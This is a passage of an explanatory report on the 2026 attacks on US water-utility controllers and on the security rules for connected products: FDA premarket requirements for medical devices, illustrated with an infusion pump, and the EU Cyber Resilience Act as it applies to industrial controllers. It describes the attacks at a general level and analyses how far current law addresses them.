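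The attackers had spent months stealing information from the heat and power plant. When they tried to wipe its computers, security software blocked them, and the heating stayed on. The wind and solar farms had weaker protection. Their internet-facing firewalls did not require a second login check, and some controllers still had default passwords.

Analysts attribute the Polish attack to Russia but disagree about which group carried it out. CERT Polska pointed to a group linked to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The security companies ESET and Dragos pointed to the military intelligence group behind the Ukrainian blackouts.

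### Oldsmar, a famous case that may not have been an attack

Oldsmar, a small city in Florida, appears in many lists of attacks on water systems. In February 2021 the county sheriff announced that an intruder had used remote-access software at the city's water treatment plant to raise the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that controls acidity, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator saw the cursor moving and quickly put the setting back. The sheriff said the change would have taken more than a day to reach taps and that other checks would have caught it, but much of the coverage described an attempted mass poisoning.

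Two years later Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's former city manager, called the incident a "non-event" and said an employee had probably changed the setting by mistake. The FBI told reporters it could not confirm a targeted intrusion. Someone may still have broken in, but the remaining evidence shows only that the waterworks had poor control over remote access, so Oldsmar is an example of a vulnerable site rather than a confirmed intrusion.

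Attackers' claims can be just as unreliable. In June 2026 a group called Handala claimed it could shut off water in US cities after breaching the California Water Service. Sean Malone of the security company BeyondTrust said nothing in the published evidence supported this, according to Hackread's *Handala Hacking Group Claims Breach of California Water Service*. The group had also claimed to have shut down Israeli military radar, but it had reached only a town hall's telephone system.

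### The April 2026 advisory

War between Iran and the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. On 7 April the FBI, CISA and other US agencies warned that a group affiliated with Iran had been disrupting programmable logic controllers (PLCs) in local government, water and energy since at least March. When it announced the advisory, the US Environmental Protection Agency confirmed that the victims included drinking water and wastewater systems (EPA, 2026).

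The attackers used rented servers and the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to controllers that were directly on the internet. They copied the project files, which contain a controller's program and settings, then changed or deleted parts of the program. They also falsified the figures on operators' screens. The attacks disrupted operations at a few organisations and lost them money.

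The agencies added more serious findings to the advisory on 22 July. At one site, the attackers had loaded a project file that left the equipment working normally but overrode the instructions that kept it within safe limits. They had also disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so a process could become dangerous without anyone noticing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026) quotes Kurt Gaudette of Dragos as saying, "Operators see normal displays."

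Stuxnet also hid a dangerous change behind normal readings, but its developers had to write a worm that could spread into an isolated plant on its own. In 2026 the controllers were already online, and the attackers could use commercial software. The results were much less severe than Stuxnet's, though, and the agencies described disruption and financial losses but no wrecked machinery.

The original advisory had focused on one manufacturer, but in the July update the agencies named three and said that any controller exposed to the internet could be at risk.

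### The summer attacks on water systems

A new wave of attacks began four days after the update. Minnesota's IT agency said a "coordinated cyberattack" had targeted more than 30 community water systems in the state on 26 and 27 July, Reuters reported in *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’* (Vicens, 2026).

Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, had one of the more serious failures. On the Monday morning, an operator found that the pump at the treatment plant had stopped. Crews took the plant offline, and the town asked residents to save water while it drew on a storage tank. Workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by controlling the pump manually (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*).

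Other towns lost automatic controls or communications but not water. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* names Plymouth, South St. Paul and Maple Plain, which kept their systems running by hand. Maple Plain briefly declared a state of emergency. Officials in these towns and in Braham said the water was safe to drink.

Reports from other states soon followed:

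- Michigan disclosed attacks on nine water systems, and an official said that all of them were operating safely, according to Casey (2026).
- Two New Jersey utilities lost their automated systems and switched to manual operation without interrupting service, as Katersky (2026), in *NJ water utilities hit by cyberattacks with suspected link to Iran*, reported.
- In Clayton County, near Atlanta, a pump station failed in the middle of the night and officials told residents to boil their water.
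- South Dakota and Alabama also reported attacks, according to Paganini (2026), in *Iran-Linked Hackers Target More US Water Infrastructure in New Jersey and Alabama*.

The attackers used a cruder method than the one in the April advisory. According to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), they changed controllers' passwords and network addresses, so operators could no longer monitor or control their equipment. At least one organisation also found altered programs at several of its sites.

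The FBI received reports of flooding and lost water pressure. Lost pressure can endanger health even if nobody tampers with the treatment chemicals, because untreated groundwater may seep into the pipes. CISA (2026) reported that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. The reassuring statements from Minnesota and Michigan therefore did not apply to every utility.

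The harm to a utility depended largely on what the controller did. Staff lost a reading if it only monitored a tank, but a pump could stop if the controller ran it. The FBI also found that utilities did better if they could switch to manual operation.

This fallback takes a lot of work. Braham disconnected its treatment plant from the internet after the attack, so someone had to be inside the building to make any change. The town's public works department has two people, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). Mayor Nate George said another employee or new security technology would strain the budget.

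### How many systems did the attackers reach?

On 30 July the FBI knew of incidents at water systems in at least seven states. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* later raised the number of states to at least 12, citing unnamed sources. *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counted at least 12 states and 100 municipalities affected.

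CISA published the first federal count in late August. It had seen malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector during July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Headlines reported this as 100 utilities, but one utility can own several exposed systems. The count also covers all of July, including the weeks before the Minnesota attacks, and an attacker can target a system without disrupting it. The CISA and CSIS figures may therefore match only by coincidence, and neither shows how many places lost water or pressure.

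The United States has roughly 50,000 water systems that serve communities year-round, so even the largest count is a small fraction of 1% of them. That is still a lot for an industrial attack. Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, told McLaughlin that he couldn't remember another time when attacks had affected operations at so many targets at once. He also knew of victims outside the water sector.

CISA found that the typical target was a PLC connected directly to a cellular modem, often with no firewall or gateway in between (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Warns Water Utilities*). Operators, vendors or integrators may have installed these modems without recording them, and routine security scans can miss them, so CISA told even well-run utilities to check for them. The FBI added that contractors sometimes set up many customers' networks the same way, so an attacker who gets into one can use the same method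 on the others.

### Who was responsible?

The US government publicly blamed an Iranian-affiliated group for the attacks described in the April advisory. It had not done the same for the late July attacks by the time CSIS published its analysis in August. The FBI's alert of 30 July refers only to "malicious cyber actors".

Federal and state investigators privately believed that Iran was probably responsible for the Minnesota attacks, according to a New York Times report cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). US intelligence officials agreed, although their agencies had not reached a firm conclusion. A memo to the water industry, obtained by DiMolfetta (2026) for *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*, mentioned Iran but gave no direct evidence.

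President Trump rejected the idea and blamed Minnesota's officials, whom he called "grossly incompetent". Governor Tim Walz replied that Trump knew exactly who was responsible. Neither offered evidence. CSIS suggested that Trump might have wanted to protect negotiations with Iran, since a formal accusation is a political decision as well as a technical one.

McLaughlin reported on 12 August that neither the Iranian government nor CyberAv3ngers had claimed responsibility for the attacks. CSIS wrote that CyberAv3ngers had claimed them, describing them as a warning to the United States and retaliation for strikes on Iran. The group may have made its statement after McLaughlin's report. The claim is weak evidence, because the group gains publicity from it whether or not it carried out the attacks, and CSIS notes that Iranian groups often exaggerate.

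The case against Iran rests on the timing, the choice of targets and a history of similar attacks. However, SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems* reports that investigators considered whether someone had imitated Iranian methods to inflame the conflict. This would not have been difficult, because the attacks needed little skill and the agencies had updated their public description of the Iranian campaign only days earlier. The July attackers also mostly locked operators out, which is easy to notice, while those in the advisory had made changes that operators might never see. Iran is still the most likely culprit, because it had the motive and had been attacking the same kind of equipment for months.

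### What has emerged since August

Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), written with Siemens and published on 30 November, gives the fullest account of the attackers' preparations. It describes a sustained campaign by CyberAv3ngers against water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. Public discussion had previously focused almost entirely on American victims.

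CyberAv3ngers spent 18 months setting up and rotating more than 65 rented servers with commercial engineering software, according to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026). The group did not need custom malware. It probably used the same software as legitimate engineers, so its traffic could look like ordinary maintenance.

In August, CSIS described the summer attacks as opportunistic and poorly planned, but a second CSIS analysis, *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026), called them "months in the making". Both descriptions can be true if CyberAv3ngers was responsible. The group could have spent a long time preparing servers and software that would work against many controllers, then attacked whichever ones it found exposed.

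Unit 42 also says that the group has moved from defacing screens to manipulating safety controls. The changes that US agencies have described were to alarms and shutdown instructions inside ordinary PLCs. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) describes the manipulation as sabotage of "computers used for safety processes", which makes it sound like Triton, but Triton attacked a separate safety system. A small waterworks may well lack one, so the alarms in its PLC could be its only automatic protection.

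Geller calls the campaign new, while Unit 42 calls it sustained. Unit 42 makes a stronger case that CyberAv3ngers has been attacking exposed controllers for a long time, but this is a company's assessment of the whole campaign and does not by itself show who locked out each Minnesota utility in July.

### Costly attacks on a few sites, simple attacks on many

Stuxnet, the Ukrainian blackouts and Triton each took months or years of work and hit between one and three organisations. Much of that work went into learning how a particular site operated. To damage a centrifuge or a power line, an attacker has to know what the equipment can withstand, which protections will respond and how to get around them. Little of this knowledge applies to other sites. Even with this knowledge, the attackers in Kyiv and Saudi Arabia made mistakes that spoiled their plans.

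The attackers at Aliquippa and in Minnesota could skip most of that work because they needed only an exposed controller with a weak or missing password. The same method worked in one town after another, but it gave them little control over the result. Braham lost its pump while other towns lost only their sensors or communications, and the attackers may not have known in advance which would happen. The Polish case falls in between, because a state-backed group spent months inside one large plant and also hit dozens of small sites through basic weaknesses.

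The site in the July update to the advisory fits this pattern less well. Its controller was exposed to the internet, like those in Minnesota, but the attackers kept the controller's normal functions and overrode the instructions that mattered for safety. To do that, someone probably had to read the site's program and work out what each part was for. It is the only case of this kind in the 2026 campaigns that the agencies have described in any detail.

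## What must a maker show before a connected medical device can be sold?

In the United States, the manufacturer of a new connected medical device usually has to satisfy the FDA that the device is secure before selling it, in a process called premarket review. The FDA has published advice on security since 2014, but Congress first wrote specific duties into law in December 2022, when it added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section took effect on 29 March 2023. According to *From Vulnerability to Violation*, a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, it lets the FDA refuse a device on security grounds alone.

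Section 524B is only about a page long. Most of the detail is in the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a guidance document of about 60 pages issued on 3 February 2026. The guidance is not binding. The word "should" in it marks a recommendation, and a manufacturer may use another method that satisfies the law. But the FDA decides whether the evidence is good enough, so a manufacturer that ignores the advice risks having its evidence rejected.

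### Which devices the law covers

Section 524B applies to what Congress called a cyber device. Under the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, a cyber device must meet three conditions:

- It includes software that the manufacturer validated, installed or authorised.
- It can connect to the internet.
- It has technological characteristics, again validated, installed or authorised by the manufacturer, that could be vulnerable to cyber threats.

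The FDA reads the second condition broadly, counting any device that could connect to the internet by any means, whether or not the manufacturer intended it to. Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and the magnetic links that clinics use to program implants all qualify. Even a USB port is enough, because a technician might briefly plug something into it during a repair. The agency argues that if a device can connect, someone may eventually connect it, and it cites the WannaCry infections in hospitals as evidence.

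The duties arise when a manufacturer applies to sell a device. Many devices, including most infusion pumps, go through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that a new product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a product already legally on the market. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence that they are safe and effective. Some low-risk devices need no application, so section 524B does not apply to them, though the FDA's advice still does. The health secretary can also exempt whole categories of device from the section.

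### What the law requires and what the FDA recommends

| Subject | Duty under section 524B | FDA advice in the 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found after sale | Submit a plan to monitor, identify and address them in a reasonable time | Name the staff responsible, the sources they will watch and the timeline for patches |
| Secure design | Maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure | Provide a threat model, a risk assessment, system diagrams and test reports |
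| Updates | Release fixes on a regular cycle, and sooner for critical flaws | Justify the length of the cycle by the risk |
| Software components | Give the FDA a software bill of materials (SBOM) | Make the list machine-readable, share it with users and add the date when support for each component ends |

The plan for flaws found after sale must include coordinated disclosure. This usually means a researcher reports a flaw privately and the manufacturer then publishes it with a fix or protective advice.

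The law requires manufacturers to release updates on a regular cycle to fix "known unacceptable vulnerabilities," and as soon as possible to fix critical vulnerabilities that could cause "uncontrolled risks." The FDA defines an uncontrolled risk as an unacceptable risk of patient harm that remains because the existing protections are inadequate. Regular updates can include fixes for flaws that pose little immediate danger, partly because software becomes harder to support when nobody updates it.

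Congress did not set a number of days for either group. The manufacturer proposes a regular update cycle and justifies it. In the FDA's example, a connected thermometer may need less frequent updates than a surgical robot, although an attacker might use the thermometer to reach other equipment. The manufacturer must make the update available, but this duty does not cover how quickly it reaches patients.

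An SBOM is a list of the software components inside a product. In December 2021, the FDA warned about a flaw in Log4j, widely used software that records a program's activity, according to the FDA's *Cybersecurity* page. Manufacturers then had to work out whether any of their devices contained it. An accurate SBOM lets them search a list instead of investigating each device. The law requires manufacturers to give the list to the FDA, but sharing it with hospitals, which need to know what is on their networks, is only recommended.

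The law also requires manufacturers to follow any further security regulations that the FDA writes under section 524B, though the agency does not have to write any.

### An infusion pump goes through review

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a new Wi-Fi infusion pump, along with a server that sends drug libraries to every pump in a hospital. The pump is a cyber device and the server is a related system, so the manufacturer has to consider the security of both.

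The manufacturer would start with a threat model, which describes who might attack the system, with what means, by what route and to what effect. The FDA recommends that manufacturers assume an attacker is on the hospital network and can alter, block or resend messages. The manufacturer therefore cannot rely on the hospital's firewall to protect the pump. It would need to show, for example, how the pump would detect that someone had changed a drug library on its way from the server. The threat model should also cover suppliers, repairs and the disposal of old pumps.

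The FDA also recommends at least four kinds of system diagram, with explanations:

- a map of the whole system, including every outside connection
- an account of how the system would resist an attack that could harm several patients at once
- the full path of an update from the manufacturer to the device
- the security of each function that matters to patients, such as setting a dose or sounding an alarm

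The diagram for harm to several patients is especially important for this pump because one server can change the limits on all the pumps. The FDA gives the example of a ward where every bedside monitor restarts at once and there are too few staff to watch the patients.

The maker must also assess the device's security risks. Safety engineers often use past failures to estimate how likely a part is to fail. The FDA considers this method unsuitable for security because past incidents do not reliably predict what an attacker will do. Doctors faced the same difficulty with the 2017 pacemaker update. Manufacturers should instead assess exploitability, or how easily someone could use a flaw, and the harm that could follow. They can assume the worst case or justify a milder rating.

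The rating should cover the device's whole life. If a tester exploits a flaw before sale, the FDA expects attackers to become more able to exploit it as the device ages. The FDA also recommends that makers design out any vulnerability on CISA's list of flaws that attackers already exploit.

The manufacturer should then test the pump to show that each security feature works and that the protections stop the threats in the threat model. It should also look for unknown flaws, for instance by sending the pump malformed data and by searching its code for built-in or default passwords. The code search should catch the kind of default maintenance passcode that O'Brien and colleagues found on most wireless pumps. In a penetration test, specialists try to break into the system as an attacker would.

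The FDA wants to know who did the testing, how long it took and how independent the testers were from the pump's designers. If an outside company did the work, the manufacturer should submit the original report and explain why it left any findings unfixed. Testing may be harder if the server runs on rented cloud computers. Chase and colleagues note that manufacturers then have to follow the cloud company's rules about what they may test. They suggest that purchasing contracts require the cloud company to have a contingency plan, since an outage could also harm patients.

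Finally, the maker should tell hospitals in the instructions how to configure the pump securely, what evidence it records after a security event and, if known, when support will end. Better records would help investigators who suspect tampering.

### When a document is missing or inadequate

Until 1 October 2023, the FDA did not immediately refuse to accept an application just because it lacked the new security details, according to Knobbe Martens' *FDA updates cybersecurity guidance*. Instead, it worked with the applicant to fill the gaps. That grace period is over, so the FDA could now refuse a pump application that lacks an SBOM before examining the pump.

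In its guidance, the FDA allows a manufacturer that cannot provide the SBOM information to explain why. An explanation might excuse a missing detail about one supplier's component, but probably not leaving out the whole SBOM, because the law requires one for every cyber device.

If a document is present but unconvincing, the FDA can ask for more test data. If the response is inadequate, it can find that the pump is not substantially equivalent to its predicate, and the manufacturer then cannot sell it on the basis of that application. The FDA gives the example of nurses' station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a recently discovered threat. If more data did not resolve the problem, the agency would probably reject the software, because nurses depend on accurate alarms.

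The 510(k) process favors devices that are similar to an older product. A manufacturer might therefore argue that its pump is secure enough because it is as secure as one from 2015. Morgan Lewis warns that this may not be sufficient if new threats have appeared since then. It is unclear how often the FDA has refused a device for this reason.

### How the guidance has changed

Congress required the FDA to review its guidance within two years of the law and periodically after that, which partly explains why there have been three versions in less than three years.

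The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2023), issued on 27 September, replaced the agency's 2014 advice. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2025), announced in June, added a section on the new law. The section explained who had to comply, which devices counted, what documents would generally satisfy each duty, and what to submit when changing a device the FDA had already authorised. The agency had published a draft of the section in March 2024 and added examples after commenters found some of the new terms unclear.

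The February 2026 version changed much less. The FDA updated its references to match a new quality regulation, which had taken effect the day before and brought US manufacturing rules closer to the international standard ISO 13485. The agency used a category reserved for minor changes and clarifications, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026). The core advice on threat models, testing and SBOMs stayed the same, so a manufacturer with a sound file from 2025 would probably need mainly to update the file's references rather than change its pump.

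### How the European Union differs

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, makes security part of the general safety requirements. Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, with attention to information security, and must set out minimum security measures, including protection against unauthorised access. MDCG 2019-16, guidance from a group of national authorities, explains how to meet these requirements but, like the FDA's guidance, is not binding.

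To sell in the EU, a manufacturer of infusion pumps would hire a notified body rather than apply to a central European agency. Notified bodies are organisations that national authorities have designated to check products against the regulation. If the pump passes, the manufacturer can put a CE mark on it and sell it across the EU.

The European requirements have similar aims to the American ones, and IntuitionLabs, a software company, describes the two as comparable. Unlike section 524B, however, the European regulation does not specifically require an SBOM or set two speeds for security updates. European manufacturers therefore have more freedom to choose their evidence, and two notified bodies could reach different conclusions about the same file.

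Europe is stricter about regular reporting after sale. Manufacturers of higher-risk devices must update a safety report at least once a year. These reports cover general safety, so they may not show how quickly a company fixes security flaws.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the EU's medical device regulation, mainly to simplify it. The changes would become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed. The EU's separate Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to devices that the medical device regulation covers.

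### Devices from before the law

Section 524B applies only to applications submitted since 29 March 2023. A manufacturer can therefore keep selling a pump that the FDA cleared in 2021 without submitting a security file, unless it changes the pump in a way that requires a new application. Hospitals can keep such hardware for decades, so some pumps from before the law could still be in use in the 2040s.

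A change to an older device can bring it under the law. If adding a wireless connection or replacing the encryption requires a new application, the FDA recommends the full set of documents. For a change unlikely to affect security, such as a new material or sterilisation method, it accepts a shorter file. The manufacturer still has to provide a plan and an SBOM, and should say whether the device has any critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks.

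Manufacturers of legacy devices may not be able to meet even these requirements. Morgan Lewis points out that the FDA did not explain in its 2025 guidance how a device that cannot take updates could comply, and did not promise leniency. The firm also writes that the statute contains no exceptions. It has none specifically for legacy devices, but the health secretary can exempt categories of devices, so the government could offer relief without a new law.

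An exemption would help manufacturers keep selling equipment that nobody can fix, but refusing one could also hurt patients if a manufacturer abandoned a useful improvement or a hospital had no good replacement. The FDA's position favours new designs, but it may discourage manufacturers from improving old ones.

In a note to the statute, Congress preserved the FDA's authority to ensure the security of devices the agency cleared before 29 December 2022. The FDA used its older safety powers this way in the recalls described earlier, usually after someone had found a flaw.

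### Reviewing a plan is not the same as checking performance

Before the pump goes on sale, the FDA can examine its design and test results, but it has only the manufacturer's promise about the next ten years. The company might later cut its security team, lose a software supplier or take too long to release a patch.

The FDA recommends three measurements that would reveal some of these problems:

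- the share of known vulnerabilities that the manufacturer has patched
- the time from finding a flaw to fixing it
- the time from releasing a patch to installing it on every device in use, as far as the manufacturer knows

A manufacturer should include these figures in its application, but a company selling its first pump has none to report. The figures should also appear in the annual reports for devices that went through premarket approval. The guidance does not describe a similar report for 510(k) devices, so the FDA might not see a pump manufacturer's figures until the company applies to sell another version.

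The duty to provide updates is legally enforceable after sale. Failing to maintain secure processes or make the required updates available is a prohibited act under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, so the FDA can act without waiting for the maker's next application. But it would first have to learn of the failure through an inspection, a complaint or a researcher's report.

A broker quoted in Medical Device Network's *FDA could intensify focus on medtech cybersecurity in 2026* predicted that the FDA would start auditing how well companies' security processes work in practice. Such audits would address the weakness directly, but this was the broker's forecast, not an FDA announcement.

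More auditing would also need staff. Reuter (2026), in *Medtech leaders discuss AI, cybersecurity and M&A at AdvaMed’s The MedTech Conference*, lists an October report that the FDA's device centre was hiring after significant staff losses. It is not clear how many security specialists had left, so this is only weak evidence that security reviews have suffered.

### Enforcement and the Illumina settlement

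The best-known case against a device company over security relied on the False Claims Act rather than section 524B. The act lets the government recover money it paid because of false statements. A whistleblower alleged that Illumina, which makes machines for reading DNA, had ignored vulnerabilities in its products and that this led to false statements under federal grants and contracts. The Justice Department pursued the claims, and Illumina settled.

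According to Morgan Lewis, the complaint and the settlement relied on the FDA's older quality regulation. Section 524B could make similar cases easier, because manufacturers now submit specific security documents that prosecutors can compare with what the company did. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026), a commentary by three lawyers, says the Justice Department is continuing its programme against cybersecurity fraud.

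The Illumina case shows that poor security can cost a manufacturer money even if nobody has attacked a patient. It is weaker evidence about the wider system, since a settlement does not establish that the allegations were true. Such a case also depends on a link to federal money and often on an insider willing to come forward, so a small company with neither could neglect its updates for years without facing one.

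### The burden on manufacturers

Morgan Lewis warns that inadequate documentation can delay a device's clearance or approval. The FDA reads the law broadly, so even the manufacturer of a device with a single USB port may have to meet these requirements.

The FDA says in its guidance that the amount of documentation should grow with the risk. A product with one USB port might need only three diagrams, covering the whole system, possible harm to several patients, and the update path, plus a few for individual functions. A networked device that also uses cloud computers would need many more. The principle is reasonable, but a small manufacturer can't tell from it how many questions a particular reviewer will ask. The burden is hardest to justify for simple, low-risk products and much easier to justify for an infusion pump, where a single flaw could affect a whole hospital.

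Companies may also struggle to know when they have done enough, because the guidance does not mandate particular technical measures. A fixed checklist would be more predictable, but it would fit some devices badly. A pacemaker's battery has to last for years, while a CT scanner has plenty of power and may run an ordinary operating system. A checklist could also go out of date while manufacturers were still designing products to meet it.

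### What researchers have found in public files

Little independent evidence exists about the quality of manufacturers' submissions. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries of devices that use machine learning. For more than 65% of the devices, the manufacturer either did not say how it had assessed security or used a method that the researchers considered inadequate. Summaries first mentioned a security risk assessment in 2014 and have done so more often in recent years.

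This is a poor measure of the current law. The researchers' data ran to April 2025 and included devices that the FDA had authorised long before section 524B existed. A public summary is much shorter than the full application, so a manufacturer may have done a thorough assessment and left it out of the summary. The researchers were also presenting their own assessment tools, and they judged existing methods partly by whether those methods covered attacks on machine learning.

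In an earlier, more detailed study of 15 devices, the same group concluded that 11 were open to attacks that feed them false data, often through connected equipment. One product, which detects eye disease caused by diabetes, used a camera that came with a Windows 7 computer. The researchers list the product's approval year as 2022, two years after Microsoft ended normal support for Windows 7. Under the FDA's current advice, the diagram of the whole system should include that computer, which would at least give a reviewer the chance to ask about it.

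A better study would compare full applications from before and after March 2023, then follow the devices to see how many serious flaws emerged and how quickly manufacturers fixed them. Outsiders would struggle to do this because full applications are generally confidential.

### What the FDA has said about attackers who use AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and invited comments until 19 October. The FDA says the paper covers how to assess the risks of these devices, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency's top guidance priorities for the following year include AI-enabled devices, generative AI and surgical robots.

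The main text of the 2026 security guidance likewise mentions AI as something a device may contain. According to Mitra and colleagues, a draft from January 2025 lists threats such as tampering with the data used to train a device's model. These are attacks on AI, and a person could carry them out without using AI.

None of these documents discusses attackers who use AI to find flaws or break into devices. FDA officials may have addressed the subject elsewhere, and the omission does not show that they consider the risk small.

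Manufacturers can still account for AI agents under the existing guidance, because a threat model can cover any attacker and the FDA already expects flaws to become easier to exploit over time. Devices already on sale are harder to address, because a manufacturer may have rated a flaw as mild in 2023 on the grounds that exploiting it took rare skill, which an AI agent might now supply. The FDA recommends updating the threat model when new threats appear, but it might not see the update until the manufacturer's next application.

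## Which rules cover industrial controllers?

No US agency has to approve the security of an ordinary PLC before it goes on sale. Section 524B applies only to medical devices, so a manufacturer can legally sell a waterworks a controller without showing anyone a threat model, an SBOM or a plan for fixing flaws. CISA publishes advice for manufacturers but cannot keep an insecure controller off the market. Most binding US rules on industrial security apply to the companies that run the equipment and cover electricity far more thoroughly than water.

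The European Union regulates the product as well. Under its *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), manufacturers must meet security requirements for most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. Their duty to report attacks began on 11 September 2026, and their other duties start on 11 December 2027.

### What European law requires of a PLC manufacturer

Before selling a PLC, the manufacturer must assess its security risks, including risks to health and safety, over the time that customers are likely to use it. The PLC must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale. Several other requirements in the Act match weaknesses described earlier:

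| Requirement | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|
| Secure settings by default | Default passwords, as at Aliquippa and the Polish energy sites |
| Protection against unauthorised access | Protocols that accept a command from anyone |
| Protection of commands, programs and settings against unauthorised changes | Altered control programs, as in the 2026 attacks |
| Records of access and changes | Logs too thin for an investigation |

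These requirements are broad, and how they apply depends on the manufacturer's own risk assessment. A manufacturer can leave out a requirement if it justifies the decision in its technical file. It might argue that a small processor could not check a signature on every command in time. An authority could reject that argument, but probably only after the PLC was on sale.

After the sale, the manufacturer must keep testing the product, fix vulnerabilities without delay and normally provide free security updates. It must also keep a list of the product's software components (an SBOM) that covers at least the main ones. Authorities can ask to see this list, but the manufacturer does not have to share it with customers. A waterworks may therefore depend on the manufacturer to learn whether a newly discovered flaw affects its controllers.

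The Act favours automatic security updates, which could be dangerous if they restarted a controller in the middle of a process. Its preamble makes an exception for industrial settings where an automatic update could interfere with operations. A manufacturer that breaks the main rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Why a PLC gets the lightest checks

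Whether a product needs an outside assessor depends on its class. Most products are in the default class, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, which manufacturers can assess themselves. Manufacturers can also assess "important" products in Class I if they follow an approved European standard. "Important" products in Class II need an outside assessor, as do a few "critical" products, such as smartcards.

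PLCs are on neither the important nor the critical list in the final Cyber Resilience Act. The European Commission's original draft, *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022), had listed PLCs intended for essential services, alongside smartcards and smart meters.

The certification company exida nevertheless expects many PLCs to count as important, but the text of the Act gives this little support. The important list includes operating systems and some security chips, but containing one of these does not by itself put a product in the same class. The class depends on the product's core function, and a PLC's core function is to run a process. In November 2025 the Commission adopted technical descriptions of the listed categories, but this did not amend the Act, as the law firm HSF Kramer points out.

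Internet modems are in Class I and firewalls are in Class II. The cellular modems that exposed many American PLCs in July 2026 would therefore face stricter checks in Europe than the controllers behind them. This makes some sense because a good firewall can protect many devices. But the controller starts and stops the pump, and its CE mark may mean only that the manufacturer assessed its own product. The FDA, by contrast, examines a new infusion pump's security file before the pump goes on sale.

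Manufacturers also have to prepare while the details are still being published. The Commission published its final guidance on 27 July 2026. It is more than 80 pages long and not binding (Jones Day, 2026). The first European standard written to support the Act followed on 18 November (European Commission, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*). The full rules take effect less than 13 months later, and designing and testing a new controller can take longer than that.

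### How long the manufacturer must support a controller

The manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period that reflects how long customers are likely to use the product. This period must be at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. The law firm Linklaters notes that the Commission's draft guidance warned against treating five years as the default. Five years would be hard to justify for a PLC with a working life of 10 to 15 years.

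Manufacturers can still argue for a support period shorter than the product's full working life. They may take into account how long competitors support similar products and how long suppliers support the main components. The Commission can set a longer minimum for a type of product if it finds that manufacturers are offering too little support. Before buying, customers must be able to see the month and year when support ends, so a utility could at least compare the end dates for two controllers.

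Most of these duties don't apply to controllers sold before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. A PLC installed in 2026 could run until 2041 without the Act requiring its manufacturer to provide any updates. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, says the final guidance makes routine security fixes less likely to bring heavy new obligations. This should help owners of old equipment, because a manufacturer might otherwise leave a 2026 controller unfixed for fear of having to certify it again.

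### The first months of reporting

The reporting duty does cover older products. It applies when a manufacturer learns that an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out three steps:

- an early warning within 24 hours
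- a fuller notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, or within a month of the second notification for an incident

The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a remedy becoming available. A flaw in an old controller could therefore go unfixed for a long time without the manufacturer missing a reporting deadline.

These notifications go to ENISA and a national incident response team, although *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) describes them as public. The national team normally passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold, but it can hold a report back in exceptional circumstances, such as when sharing the details would create a serious risk. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and what they can do. This may be difficult with PLCs, because a manufacturer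 that sells through distributors and integrators may not know which waterworks use its controllers.

It is also unclear how the duty would apply to the simplest attacks. If someone loaded malicious code into controllers, as in Poland, the manufacturer would probably have to report it, because the Act counts malicious code in a product as a severe incident. If an intruder changed the password on a controller that its owner had left open to the internet, the manufacturer might argue that the product had no flaw, but the definition of a severe incident is broad enough for an authority to disagree.

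ENISA's reporting website was not yet available on 3 September, according to Brombach, but it was running by 14 September, according to Markovic (2026) in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*. So companies had about a week at most to try it before the reporting duty began. Little is public about the reports themselves. ENISA's first trend analysis and the Commission's review of the website are both due by September 2028, so outsiders may wait nearly two years for good evidence that reporting helps.

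### What the IEC 62443 standards certify

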